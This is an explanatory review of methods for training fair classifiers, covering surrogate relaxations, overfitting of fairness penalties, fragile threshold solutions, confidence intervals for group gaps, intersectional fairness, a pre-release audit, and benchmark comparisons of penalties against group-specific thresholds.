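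Rahman and colleagues traced curves for four data sets with the same small neural network. On Adult, accuracy started at 84.9%, stayed fairly stable at low values of λ, and fell more noticeably at higher ones. On MEPS, a US survey of medical care, accuracy rose slightly at first. On the small German Credit data set, the curves zigzagged, and no fairness measure could consistently be improved with the least loss of accuracy. Their COMPAS curve starts at 96.6% accuracy, far above the 68% that Lin and Booth report. This suggests that one of the inputs leaked the label, so the curve is not a good guide to how much accuracy is lost by improving fairness in that data set.

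Rivas and Frank's curve has the most usable numbers. They trained models on Adult to withstand small input changes chosen to cause errors, and tested five budgets for the gap between men and women. The table gives averages over three seeds, measured on attacked inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high earners and low earners.

| Budget τ | Logistic regression: balanced accuracy | Logistic regression: parity gap | Neural network: balanced accuracy | Neural network: parity gap |
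|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 70.7% | 15.4 points | 73.1% | 14.8 points |
| 0.015 | 67.3% | 9.2 points | 71.1% | 9.6 points |
| 0.005 | 59.0% | 0.3 points | 67.0% | 2.9 points |

Both curves get steeper towards parity, as in the solved case. For logistic regression, removing each point of gap lowers balanced accuracy by 0.5 points between the first two budgets and by 0.9 points between the last two. For the neural network, the drops are 0.4 and 0.6 points.

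Quantities other than the parity gap also change along such a curve. When there was no attack, the neural network trained without a budget had a true positive rate 8.7 points higher for men than for women. With a budget of τ = 0.015, the rate was 8.7 points higher for women, so the budget reversed the equal opportunity gap without shrinking it.

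## Checking whether a low penalty produced fair decisions

The penalty at the end of training is computed from soft predictions for the people in the training data. A bank, for example, would use the classifier to make yes-or-no decisions about new applicants. Those decisions can be unfair even if the penalty is close to zero, so a developer has to measure their fairness separately.

### Relaxing the decision rule

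Many classifiers compute a score f(x) and approve everyone whose score is above zero, which corresponds to a probability above 0.5. The approval rate is then the average of a step function that is 1 for positive scores and 0 otherwise. Gradient-based training can't use this function because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the penalty replaces it with a smoother one, called a relaxation or surrogate. For example, the penalty can use the average probability of approval instead of the approval rate.

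Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a model can satisfy a relaxed fairness condition perfectly and still be very unfair. They began with the linear relaxation that Zafar and colleagues introduced in 2017, which replaces the step function with the score f(x) and so compares the groups' average scores. Adding the same constant to every score can change who gets a loan without changing the difference between those averages. The relaxed gap is therefore the same for every value of the model's intercept, even when the real gap changes.

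Flexible models can also satisfy the linear relaxation by giving a few people extreme scores. Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. Approved applicants score 1 and rejected ones score −1, so the averages are 0.2 and −0.2. If the model raises the score of one approved applicant in group B from 1 to 41, both averages are 0.2 and the relaxed gap is zero, but no decision has changed. Lohaus and colleagues found the same kind of failure with 1,000 people from the Adult data, where a stricter limit on the relaxed gap reduced the parity gap for simple models but had no effect for complex ones.

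One person has less effect on an average of probabilities. Their probability can change by at most 1, which moves the average of 100 people by at most one percentage point. But two groups with equal average probabilities can still receive unequal decisions, as in the two-score case.

Other relaxations follow the step more closely, at a price:

- The convex-concave relaxation uses min(0, f(x)), which counts only the scores of rejected people. It is closer to the real gap, but the resulting problem is hard to solve, and there is no guarantee of finding the best model.
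- Wu and colleagues proposed bounding the gap from above with one function and from below with another, which gives an easier problem and a formal guarantee. On the artificial data that Lohaus and colleagues used, no model could satisfy both bounds unless the permitted gap was above 113 percentage points. A parity gap can't exceed 100.
- Padh and colleagues use tanh(c × max(0, f(x))). At c = 5, an approved applicant with a score of 0.1 counts as 0.46 of an approval, and one with a score of 0.5 counts as 0.99. A larger c is more accurate but gives training less useful gradients. The function is also flat for everyone the bank rejects, so the penalty gives training no direct reason to raise a rejected applicant's score.

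Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, is the binary search for λ mentioned in the previous section. It uses a crude relaxation as the penalty but measures the real gap. The penalty can be positive or negative, so a large enough λ takes the model past parity. If the objective is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature) and some technical conditions hold, the real gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero at some smaller λ. On six data sets, SearchFair always brought the gap close to zero, and only one of the other trained methods matched it. On Adult, however, every method that reached parity predicted nearly the same outcome for everybody. The convexity condition also rules out most neural networks.

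A developer can test for a bad relaxation by computing the fairness gap at every λ, first from average soft predictions and then from final decisions. If the gap in soft predictions falls as λ rises but the gap in decisions doesn't, a closer relaxation or a simpler model may help. Either way, the choice of λ should depend on the gap in decisions.

### When minimising a surrogate is enough

In November 2026 Song and colleagues worked out exactly when a smooth objective leads to the best decisions for a given λ. Their conditions concern the slopes of the losses at a score of zero, where decisions change. Let a₊ and a₋ be the slopes of the prediction loss for people who repay and people who default, and let b_A and b_B be the slopes of the fairness loss for groups A and B. (The objective subtracts λ times the fairness loss.) For demographic parity, with both kinds of error equally costly and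 a classifier that doesn't see the group, the conditions are:

1. a₊ < a₋
2. a₊ − a₋ = b_A − b_B
3. (a₊ + a₋)/2 = λ [ π b_A + (1 − π) b_B ]

where π is group A's share of applicants. The first condition means that raising a score must do more good for someone who repays than for someone who defaults. The second puts the two losses on the same scale. The third makes the slopes balance for an applicant who has an even chance of repaying and whose features reveal nothing about the group.

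Logistic loss has slopes of −½ and ½. Song and colleagues pair it with a fairness loss whose slopes are π − 1 for group A and π for group B. Both differences are −1, and both sides of the third condition are zero, so all three conditions hold.

The algebra in the proof also shows which violations matter. If the two differences in the second condition have the same sign but different sizes, the model's decisions are optimal for a different λ from the one the developer set. That is harmless if the developer chooses λ by measuring the gap. Violating the third condition is worse, because it shifts the approval threshold for everyone.

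Training rarely reaches the exact minimum, so Song and colleagues also bound the resulting error. In the logistic example, if the smooth objective is within e of its minimum, the real objective is within √(e/2) of its own. If the smooth objective is 0.02 above its minimum, the bound guarantees only that the real objective is within 0.10 of its minimum. Guaranteeing that it is within 0.01 requires reducing the smooth objective's excess to 0.0002.

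The fairness loss in this example is the same linear relaxation that Lohaus and colleagues criticised. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues prove that the model makes the right decisions for a given λ, not that a relaxed gap of zero means a real gap of zero. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a classifier that can take any form, and a λ small enough for the objective to have a minimum.

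Setting the penalty weight λ too high can widen the gap that the penalty is meant to close. In a test on 150,000 credit records, a support vector machine was trained to detect borrowers who would default, with a penalty on the difference in detection rates between people under 25 and everyone else. Without the penalty, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. It fell to 0.15 points at λ = 0.9, with almost no change in the cost of errors, but rose to 48.9 points at λ = 2. Above about λ = 1.1, the fairness term outweighs the prediction loss, and the scores drift in the direction that the penalty favours. The fairness term improves throughout, so a developer who watched only that term would miss the widening gap.

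### Fairness that does not carry over to new data

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, argue that large networks overfit to fairness penalties. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its performance on men and women. Their measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The table gives the absolute gap between the sexes in percentage points, averaged over the five conditions:

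| Penalty | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equal loss, on training data | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalised odds, on training data | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Parity, on training data | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Equal loss, on validation data | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Equalised odds, on validation data | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Parity, on validation data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

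Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the small gaps in the training column to the network's near-perfect fit. For one of the conditions, the unpenalised network's AUC was 99.6% for both sexes on training data and about 68% on validation data. A perfect model always satisfies equalised odds, so a penalty for violating it is close to zero when the fit is near perfect. A parity penalty stays large if the labels differ between the groups.

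The explanation is sound, but the test column is weak evidence that penalties made the network less fair, because it comes from only 234 images. If 20 patients of each sex have a condition and 100 do not, an AUC of 85% has a standard error of almost 6 points for each sex, and chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 6 points between the sexes. On the validation data, which contain some 44,700 images, the penalties applied during training changed the gap by less than half a point, so it is safer to conclude that they had very little effect.

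The same researchers' test on face recognition is more convincing, because it used 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people who did not appear in the training data. The method made the network separate women's faces from each other more widely during training, instead of adding a penalty. The gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people from the training data, but rose from 4.2 points to 8.1 on photographs of new people. A developer should therefore split data by person rather than by record. For example, if a bank customer has several loans, they should all be on the same side of the split.

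Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, propose training with two data sets. The program adjusts the model's parameters on the first and the penalty weights on the second. If the model exceeds a fairness limit on the second set, the program increases the weight for that limit. The second set directly determines only a few weights, so the model has little room to overfit to it.

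Cotter and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between fairness on the second set and fairness on new people. The limit depends on the number of fairness conditions and the size of the second set, but not on the size of the model. It is loose. For two equal groups, a cap on the parity gap in each direction and 10,000 people in the second set, their formula gives roughly 12 points at 95% confidence, whereas ordinary sampling error would be about 2 points. Another drawback is that the proof covers a classifier that picks at random among models from different stages of training, which few banks would want to use.

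They tested a simplified version on artificial data designed to cause overfitting. The models had to recognise at least 97% of positive cases. Splitting the data between the two purposes consistently brought the models closer to that target on new data than using all the data for both. Splitting slightly reduced accuracy, and it helped most with the largest networks.

This seems to contradict the last three rows of the table, where a penalty on separate data also failed. The results differ because Cherepanova and colleagues let the penalty on the separate data change the whole network, which has enough parameters to overfit that data too. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a compromise in which the developer adjusts only the network's last layer for fairness. Cotter and colleagues' method is weak when the network fits its training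 data perfectly, because an equalised-odds penalty on that data is then almost zero and raising its weight achieves little. The developer would first have to stop training earlier or use a smaller network.

### Scores that land on the threshold

Penalising the real gap in decisions would avoid relaxations. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) does this with mixed-integer optimisation, which represents each decision as exactly 0 or 1, but exact solutions are still impractical for more than about 100 people. Allowing values between 0 and 1 makes the problem easier to solve, but everyone can then be counted as half approved, so the gap is zero for any model and the fairness term has no effect.

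Deza and colleagues therefore developed a tighter relaxation, which handles 2,000 people in about five seconds, and a procedure that improves the result by changing one of the model's weights at a time. They prove that the best new value for a weight is either the one that would be best if fairness were ignored or one that puts somebody's score exactly on a threshold. Because the gap changes only when someone crosses a threshold, only accuracy matters between crossings, and the program moves scores just far enough to change the gap. If a person's score is exactly on the threshold, the program can count the decision either way, whichever makes the gap smaller.

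Such a solution can be fragile. Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. The program lowers the scores of ten approved applicants in group A to exactly 0.50 and counts them as rejected, then raises the scores of ten rejected applicants in group B to exactly 0.50 and counts them as approved. By the program's count, each group has 50 approvals. But the bank's software applies one rule to everyone. The groups have 60 and 50 approvals if it approves scores of 0.50 or above, and 50 and 40 if it approves only scores above 0.50, so the actual gap is 10 percentage points either way.

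To check for this, the developer can raise and lower the threshold by a point and see whether the gap jumps. Requiring a margin during training would prevent the problem, for example by counting people as approved only above 0.52 and as rejected only below 0.48. Exact methods can still be worth using. On small artificial data sets, Deza and colleagues found that exact solutions did better than relaxed ones on new data too.

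### How uncertain a measured gap is

Suppose the bank's test data contain 100 qualified applicants in group B and 1,000 in group A, and the model approves about 60% of each. The standard error of the gap in true positive rates is

√( 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 ) = 0.051

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 10 points, in each direction. If the measured gap is 5 points in favour of group A, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 15 points in favour of group A to 5 points in favour of group B. Even if the model were perfectly fair, the measured gap would have an average size of 4 points, favouring one group or the other.

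Almost all of this uncertainty comes from group B, the smaller group, so the margin would still be 9.6 points with 10,000 qualified applicants in group A. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 580 qualified applicants in group B. Equal opportunity compares only qualified people, so if 10% of group B qualify, the bank needs records for nearly 6,000 people from that group. It can collect extra records from group B for the test set because each group's rate is calculated separately.

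To show that its gap is below 5 points, the bank needs the whole interval to lie between −5 and 5. With 100 qualified people in group B, the interval is too wide to fit in that range, whatever the model does. An interval that merely includes zero is not evidence of fairness, though it is often misread that way.

Song and colleagues' full credit data set has 150,000 records, but only about 10,000 borrowers defaulted, and about 217 of those were under 25. At the unpenalised model's detection rate of 36%, the measured gap has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The original gap of 12.7 points is therefore clearly real, but the reported gap of 0.15 points at λ = 0.9 is compatible with a true gap of 6 points in either direction. Song and colleagues also picked that λ because its measured gap was so small.

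Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than measuring either model's gap, because most decisions are the same under both models. Suppose the penalised model approves 10 of the 100 qualified people in group B whom the unpenalised model rejects, and nothing else changes. The true positive rate in group B rises by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The bank can say with some confidence that the penalty helped, even though it can't say how large a gap remains.

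These margins reflect only the choice of test data, not the variation between training runs.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can be fair to men and women, and fair to younger and older people, but unfair to older men and younger women. Here are a bank's approval rates for four groups of equal size:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Women | 30% | 70% | 50% |
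| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A penalty on sex and another on age can both be zero even when approval rates differ by 40 points between groups defined by sex and age together. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. But if decisions are independent of the full combination of attributes, they are also independent of each attribute and of every smaller combination.

Making a model fairer for one attribute can also make it less fair for another that the developer never considered. In Cherepanova and colleagues' X-ray experiment, an equal-loss penalty reduced the AUC gap between the sexes for one condition from 8.8 points to 1.6, but differences between age groups grew. The age groups come from the same 234 images. They also tested a face recognition model, trained to improve accuracy on women, on a larger set of photographs with race labels. Its accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian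 faces, which already had the lowest accuracy, and by 2.6 points for Indian faces.

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, designed a penalty for several attributes of different types, such as sex, ethnicity and age. It uses distance covariance, which resembles HSIC but compares distances between people instead of kernel similarities. It is large if people who are far apart in their attributes also tend to be far apart in their predictions, and it detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. Lee and colleagues offer two versions:

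- Joint distance covariance measures the mutual dependence among the prediction and all the attributes. It relies on strong assumptions when the attributes are related to each other.
- Concatenated distance covariance, which is new, joins the attributes into a single list of numbers for each person and measures the dependence between that list and the prediction. It relaxes those assumptions, and reduced unfairness as well as the joint version or sometimes better.

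The result of the concatenated version depends on the units of each attribute. If age is in years and sex is 0 or 1, a 30-year age difference outweighs any difference in sex, so a developer should first put the attributes on comparable scales. Computation grows with the square of the number of people, while for an earlier kernel method that also handled mixed attributes it grows with the cube.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method by predicting reoffending on the COMPAS data. A penalty that only distinguished Caucasian from non-Caucasian defendants reduced the difference between those two groups, but large differences remained between men and women and among non-Caucasian ethnic groups. With a penalty on sex and detailed ethnicity together, the average predicted probability was similar for every combination of the two. A court that sorts defendants into risk categories would still have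 to check those categories, because this result only covers average probabilities.

Checking combinations of attributes leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and three age bands make 36 combinations. A test set of 2,000 people has about 55 in each on average, and an approval rate of 50% among 55 people has a margin of error of 13 points. Comparing only the extremes also exaggerates differences between groups. If eight groups of 100 qualified people each were treated equally, with a true positive rate of 60%, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 14 points on average.

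A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the largest gap between groups. The developer randomly shuffles the group labels among the people in the test data, recalculates the largest gap, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. For equal opportunity, the developer should shuffle labels only among qualified people.

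### An audit before release

1. **Reserve the test data.** Set aside people who played no part in training, in the choice of λ or in the choice of thresholds. Count the qualified people in the smallest group and work out the margin of error before looking at any results. If the margin is wider than the gap that the organisation is willing to accept, collect more data first.
2. **Measure final decisions.** Use the same thresholds, rounding and manual overrides as in practice. Record the approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for each group, for both the penalised model and one trained with λ = 0. Repeat with the threshold slightly higher and slightly lower.
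3. **Locate the source of any gap.** Calculate the gap from soft predictions and from decisions, on training data and on test data. If soft predictions and decisions disagree on the training data, the relaxation is at fault. If decisions are fair on the training data only, the model has probably overfitted.
4. **Add confidence intervals.** One simple method is to draw people at random from each group, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original group, and then recalculate the gap. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 such draws gives the interval. Using the same draws for both models gives an interval for the improvement.
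5. **Check combined groups.** List the combinations in advance, along with attributes that the penalty did not cover. Report the size of each group, and use the permutation test for the largest gap. Treat a group of 20 people as a reason to collect more data, whether its measured gap is large or small.
6. **Train a new adversary.** This step matters if anyone will see or reuse the scores. The adversary from training may have been too weak, and one that labels everybody the same has not shown that the scores hide the group. Freeze the model and train several new classifiers, such as a logistic regression and a set of decision trees, to guess the group from the score on half of the test data. For equalised odds, give them the label too, and compare their results with guesses from the label alone. For parity, measure their accuracy on the other half as the average of the accuracies for the two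 groups. Twice the best accuracy minus 1 estimates the parity gap that someone could produce from the scores. With 500 people from each group in the second half, that estimate has a margin of about 6 points.

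## Comparing penalties with each other and with adjusted thresholds

An audit shows whether one penalised model is fair enough, but not whether another method would have done better. Most comparisons so far come from researchers who designed one of the methods tested, and their rankings conflict. Baharlouei and colleagues found that a Rényi penalty beat HSIC, and Lowy and colleagues found that FERMI beat the Rényi penalty. Liu and colleagues then reported that a Rényi penalty produced lower accuracy and a larger parity gap than HSIC.

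### A benchmark with shared conditions

Han and colleagues built their benchmark, FFB, because published results were hard to compare. Earlier papers reported accuracies on the Adult census data that differed by up to 17 percentage points, far more than most penalties reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues prepared every data set the same way and ran 45,079 experiments, using 14,428 GPU hours.

The benchmark covers only methods that act during training: mean-gap penalties for the three fairness conditions, the prejudice remover, HSIC, adversarial debiasing, and Madras and colleagues' method, in which the adversary receives internal features. It includes no Rényi or MMD penalty and no post-processing. Every task has a yes-or-no outcome and two groups.

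Before testing any penalty, Han and colleagues trained ordinary models ten times on each data set, with different splits and random seeds, to check whether the models were unfair. On German Credit, the equalised-odds gap between men and women averaged 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.6. On a census task about who had moved house, the parity gap was only 0.2 points. Han and colleagues advise against using either data set to judge fairness methods, because a penalty can appear to work by chance on German Credit and there is almost no gap to remove on the census task. Baharlouei and colleagues used German Credit, as did Lowy and colleagues.

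To combine the remaining results, Han and colleagues divided each model's accuracy and unfairness by those of an ordinary model. HSIC had the best trade-off overall. Its lead was clearest on tabular data, while on photographs it did relatively worse in both accuracy and fairness. One of the two unfairness measures, the area between the groups' score curves, favours HSIC over penalties that compare only averages. The ranking also comes from plots, without a stated margin, so it is hard to say how much a developer would gain by switching to HSIC.

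Adversarial debiasing produced scattered points instead of a trade-off curve. Raising the weight generally made models fairer with the other methods, but not with adversarial debiasing. Han and colleagues used the gradient-reversal version, which has no projection, so in theory the weight should have controlled the trade-off. The problem is probably in the training rather than the objective.

Even with the other methods, unfairness fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tabular data and photographs, though accuracy fluctuated more on a set of online comments. If a developer stops training at an arbitrary step, the model may seem fair only because unfairness happened to be low at that step. Han and colleagues got steadier results by dividing the learning rate by 10 every 50 steps and stopping once it fell below 0.00001.

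### The Adult results from December 2025

Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty with a wider range of methods. These are their averages over ten runs on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute and gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Mean gap | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
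| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Rényi correlation, neural estimator | 80.1% | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Hardt and colleagues' post-processing | 80.3% | 5.8 | 2.1 |

The adversary reduced accuracy by four points without narrowing the parity gap, which is consistent with the scattered results in FFB. But the two studies used very similar data and training schedules, so they are not fully independent.

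The results in the Rényi row come from the neural estimator, which Liu and colleagues describe as noisy and sensitive to its settings. Since sex has two values in these data, they could have used Baharlouei and colleagues' exact formula instead of a second network. The row is therefore little evidence of how well the exact version of the penalty works.

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty looks best because it alone combines two small gaps with accuracy above 83%. It also had the best trade-off curve. The parity gap began to climb steeply at about 82% accuracy under the other penalties, compared with 85% under Cauchy-Schwarz.

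But the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's row in the table is surprising. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. Suppose a model satisfies parity and finds half of the high earners of each sex. If it wrongly predicts a high income for 5% of low-earning men, it must do so for about 15% of low-earning women. The ordinary model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment found 55% of high-earning women with a false positive rate of only 2.5%. To close both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap, a model would have to become much worse at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty ignores the label, so it does not favor such a model. Most of the other parity penalties widened the equal opportunity gap.

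The paper's additional tests also conflict with the table. Liu and colleagues say in one place that they set the kernel width by the median heuristic, and in another that they used a width such as 10. In their test of different widths, a width of 10 gave a parity gap of 20.3 points, larger than with no penalty, which is plausible because a kernel that wide barely distinguishes between scores. At a width of 1, the Gaussian kernel gave 84.7% accuracy in one test and 24.8% in another, and a model would get about the lower figure by predicting a high income for everybody. Until someone else reproduces the main result, it is weak grounds for preferring this penalty.

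All the penalties reduced accuracy much more on photographs. The task was to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face as attractive, and the network trained without a penalty had a parity gap of 52 points between men and women. Every penalty cut the gap to 4 points or less, but accuracy fell from 78% to between 62% and 66%. Guessing would be right about half the time on this data.

### Why new methods win in their own papers

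Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most carefully. Liu and colleagues tried 15 weights for their own Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, from 0.000001 to 150, compared with eight for the prejudice remover, from 0.05 to 1, and ten for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5. They list none for the Rényi penalty. If another method's best weight lies outside the range tested, that method looks worse than it is.

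A competing method can also do badly because it was poorly implemented, as probably happened with the correlation penalty in Prost and colleagues' tests. The choice of fairness measure matters too. Post-processing has the smallest equal opportunity gap in the table above, and its parity gap of 5.8 points should not count against it, because it does not aim for parity.

Chance can also affect which method wins. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues found that fairness methods were sensitive to how the data were split for training and testing. A method that wins on a few small data sets may therefore not win with a different split, and a new method that loses is less likely to be published.

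This can happen without bad faith, and it happens in other fields too. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, point to similar findings about search engines, recommender systems and image generators, where apparent progress often came from weak baselines. They argue that the weak baseline in fairness research has been post-processing.

### How separate thresholds work

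Post-processing starts from a finished model that gives each applicant a score. For each group, the bank computes the false positive rate and true positive rate at every possible threshold, and these pairs form the group's ROC curve. The bank can also reach any point on the straight line between two points of the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds for each applicant.

Exact equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 10%, the bank can approve 80% of the repayers in group A but only 60% in group B, because its scores are less informative for B. It cannot raise B's true positive rate to 80% while keeping the false positive rate at 10%. One solution is to use the score for a random 71% of group A's applicants and approve a random 10% of the rest. Group A's true positive rate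 then falls to 0.71 × 80% + 0.29 × 10% ≈ 60%, and its false positive rate stays at 10%.

If the bank allows a gap of 5 points, it can use the score for 79% of group A and approve 65% of the repayers. Cruz and Hardt developed a method that finds the best solution for any permitted gap r:

1. Choose a pair of rates for each group from those its scores can reach.
2. Require both rates to differ by no more than r between any two groups.
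3. Among the choices that remain, minimise

(false positive rate) × (share who default) × (loss per bad loan) + (1 − true positive rate) × (share who repay) × (loss per missed borrower)

where the rates are averages over all the groups. Every condition is linear, so standard software can solve the problem, and the result is a threshold for each group, or a random mixture of thresholds. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a permitted gap of 5 points was enough to make random decisions unnecessary.

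### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually applied post-processing until the gap was exactly zero, then compared the result with penalised models that were more accurate because they still had a gap. Researchers also compared methods built on different models, so a fairness method could score higher because its underlying model predicted better.

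Their solution to the second problem, unprocessing, takes a model trained for fairness and gives each group the threshold that makes its decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's scores are. Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a 30-point gap, while a penalised model has 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap. Neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises the penalised model's accuracy only to 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Setting thresholds on those scores for a 10-point gap should then give at least 80% accuracy, and the bank can check whether it does.

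Cruz and Hardt tested this on a large scale. Their main data came from the American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people for each of five tasks, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. They compared four racial groups, repeated the tests with the two largest, and added a survey of medical care. In each of these 11 settings they did the following:

1. Train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of model and fairness method, with randomly chosen settings.
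2. Unprocess all of them on validation data.
3. Pick the one with the highest accuracy, paying no attention to fairness.
4. Calculate group thresholds for that model at every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

With adjusted thresholds, the single most accurate model matched (within the 95% confidence intervals) or beat every other model, at every size of gap and in every setting.

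Fairness training can still be useful. In the main tests, the most accurate model for three of the five tasks was one trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed. For the other two, it was an ordinary model. Extra computation may explain the fairness-trained models' advantage, since one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. A developer can therefore include penalised models among the candidates, choose the most accurate after unprocessing, and then set thresholds.

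The study measured only equalised odds and used only tabular data. It tested two fairness methods that change the data before training and three that impose constraints during training, but no adversary, Rényi penalty or other dependence penalty. Its data sets were also very large. A bank with 100 qualified applicants in its smaller group would have to set that group's threshold from very noisy rates, so the gap on new applicants could be much wider than planned.

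### When thresholds are the best choice

Cruz and Hardt did not find their result surprising, because Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved a related theorem in 2016. If a model's scores have close to the lowest possible squared loss, post-processing them is close to the best that any method can do under equalised odds. To see why this holds for perfect scores, let r be an applicant's true probability of repaying, given the applicant's features and group.

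1. Under any decision rule, a group's true positive rate is the average of r times the probability of approval, divided by the group's repayment rate. Its false positive rate is the same with 1 − r and the default rate.
2. Take all the applicants in one group who have the same r, and give each of them the average of their approval probabilities. Neither rate changes.
3. So whatever error rates a rule achieves, a rule that uses only r and the group can achieve them too.
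4. For a given false positive rate, approving the applicants with the highest r first gives the highest true positive rate. That is a threshold. To reach a lower true positive rate, the bank can mix in random decisions.

The same reasoning applies to parity, and it agrees with the rule from the section on setting λ, where the best penalised decisions also used a separate threshold for each group.

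Blake Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that post-processing can fail for some losses and predictors. Suppose, for example, that half of all applicants repay, and group membership matches repayment in 95% of cases. A second feature, such as a clean credit record, matches repayment in 90% of cases and is unrelated to the group once repayment is known. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores the credit record and approves everyone in one group and no one in the other. Post-processing those decisions to satisfy equalised odds cannot give better than 50% accuracy, because everyone within a group has the same decision. A classifier that used only the credit record would satisfy equalised odds exactly and be 90% accurate.

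The bank avoids this problem if it keeps the scores. In the group that mostly repays, applicants with a clean record have a 99% chance of repaying, and those without one have a 68% chance. In the other group, the figures are 32% and 1%. A threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second approves everyone with a clean record and nobody else. Post-processing should therefore start from probabilities rather than decisions.

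Thresholds can also fall short if the model is too simple to estimate r well. A logistic regression has only one weight per feature, and the weights that are best without a fairness constraint may be a poor starting point for fair decisions. Unlike adjusted thresholds, a penalty can change those weights. Cruz and Hardt suggest that this problem did not appear in their data because gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, gives nearly optimal scores on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

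### FERMI's contrary result

Lowy and colleagues report the opposite. In their tests with logistic regression, FERMI had better trade-off curves than every post-processing method they tried on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. But in Cruz and Hardt's tests, no model based on logistic regression came close to the best trade-offs on any of the five main tasks. FERMI's advantage may therefore not hold against adjusted thresholds on a stronger model.

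The data may also explain part of the difference. Cruz and Hardt avoided German Credit, which is small, dates from the 1970s and does not reliably record sex. They also avoided COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement errors and leaked labels in it. On small data sets like these, thresholds are hard to estimate and chance has more influence on the ranking. Lowy and colleagues also tuned their own method, and a post-processing method that enforces exact equality gives only one point to compare with FERMI's whole curve.

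A fair test of the two claims would be to train FERMI on the large census tasks, unprocess its models, and compare them with gradient-boosted models with adjusted thresholds at the same gap. Cruz and Hardt have published their code, which makes this fairly easy.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, mainly wanted to know whether prompting a large language model gives fairer predictions than conventional methods. It did not. Their tests also put adversarial debiasing next to two post-processing methods. One equalises error rates, and the other, reject option classification, changes decisions about people near the threshold. The results for sex are averages over three random splits, with gaps in percentage points:

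| Data | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Adult | Adversary | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Adult | Equalised error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Adult | Reject option | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| COMPAS | None | 64.6% | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| COMPAS | Adversary | 65.0% | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| COMPAS | Equalised error rates | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
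| COMPAS | Reject option | 64.7% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

On Adult, the adversary looks like the best way to achieve parity. It reduced the gap by 13 points and lost less than one point of accuracy, whereas the reject option lost more than seven. But the reject option raised the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, so its settings may have favoured that measure over plain accuracy. The adversary also more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, and someone who wanted equalised odds would choose post-processing.

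On COMPAS, the adversary widened the gap between men and women but roughly halved the parity gap by race, from 28.7 points to 13.7. This is more evidence that its results are hard to predict. Li and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal gaps, so their table doesn't show whether thresholds are better in general.

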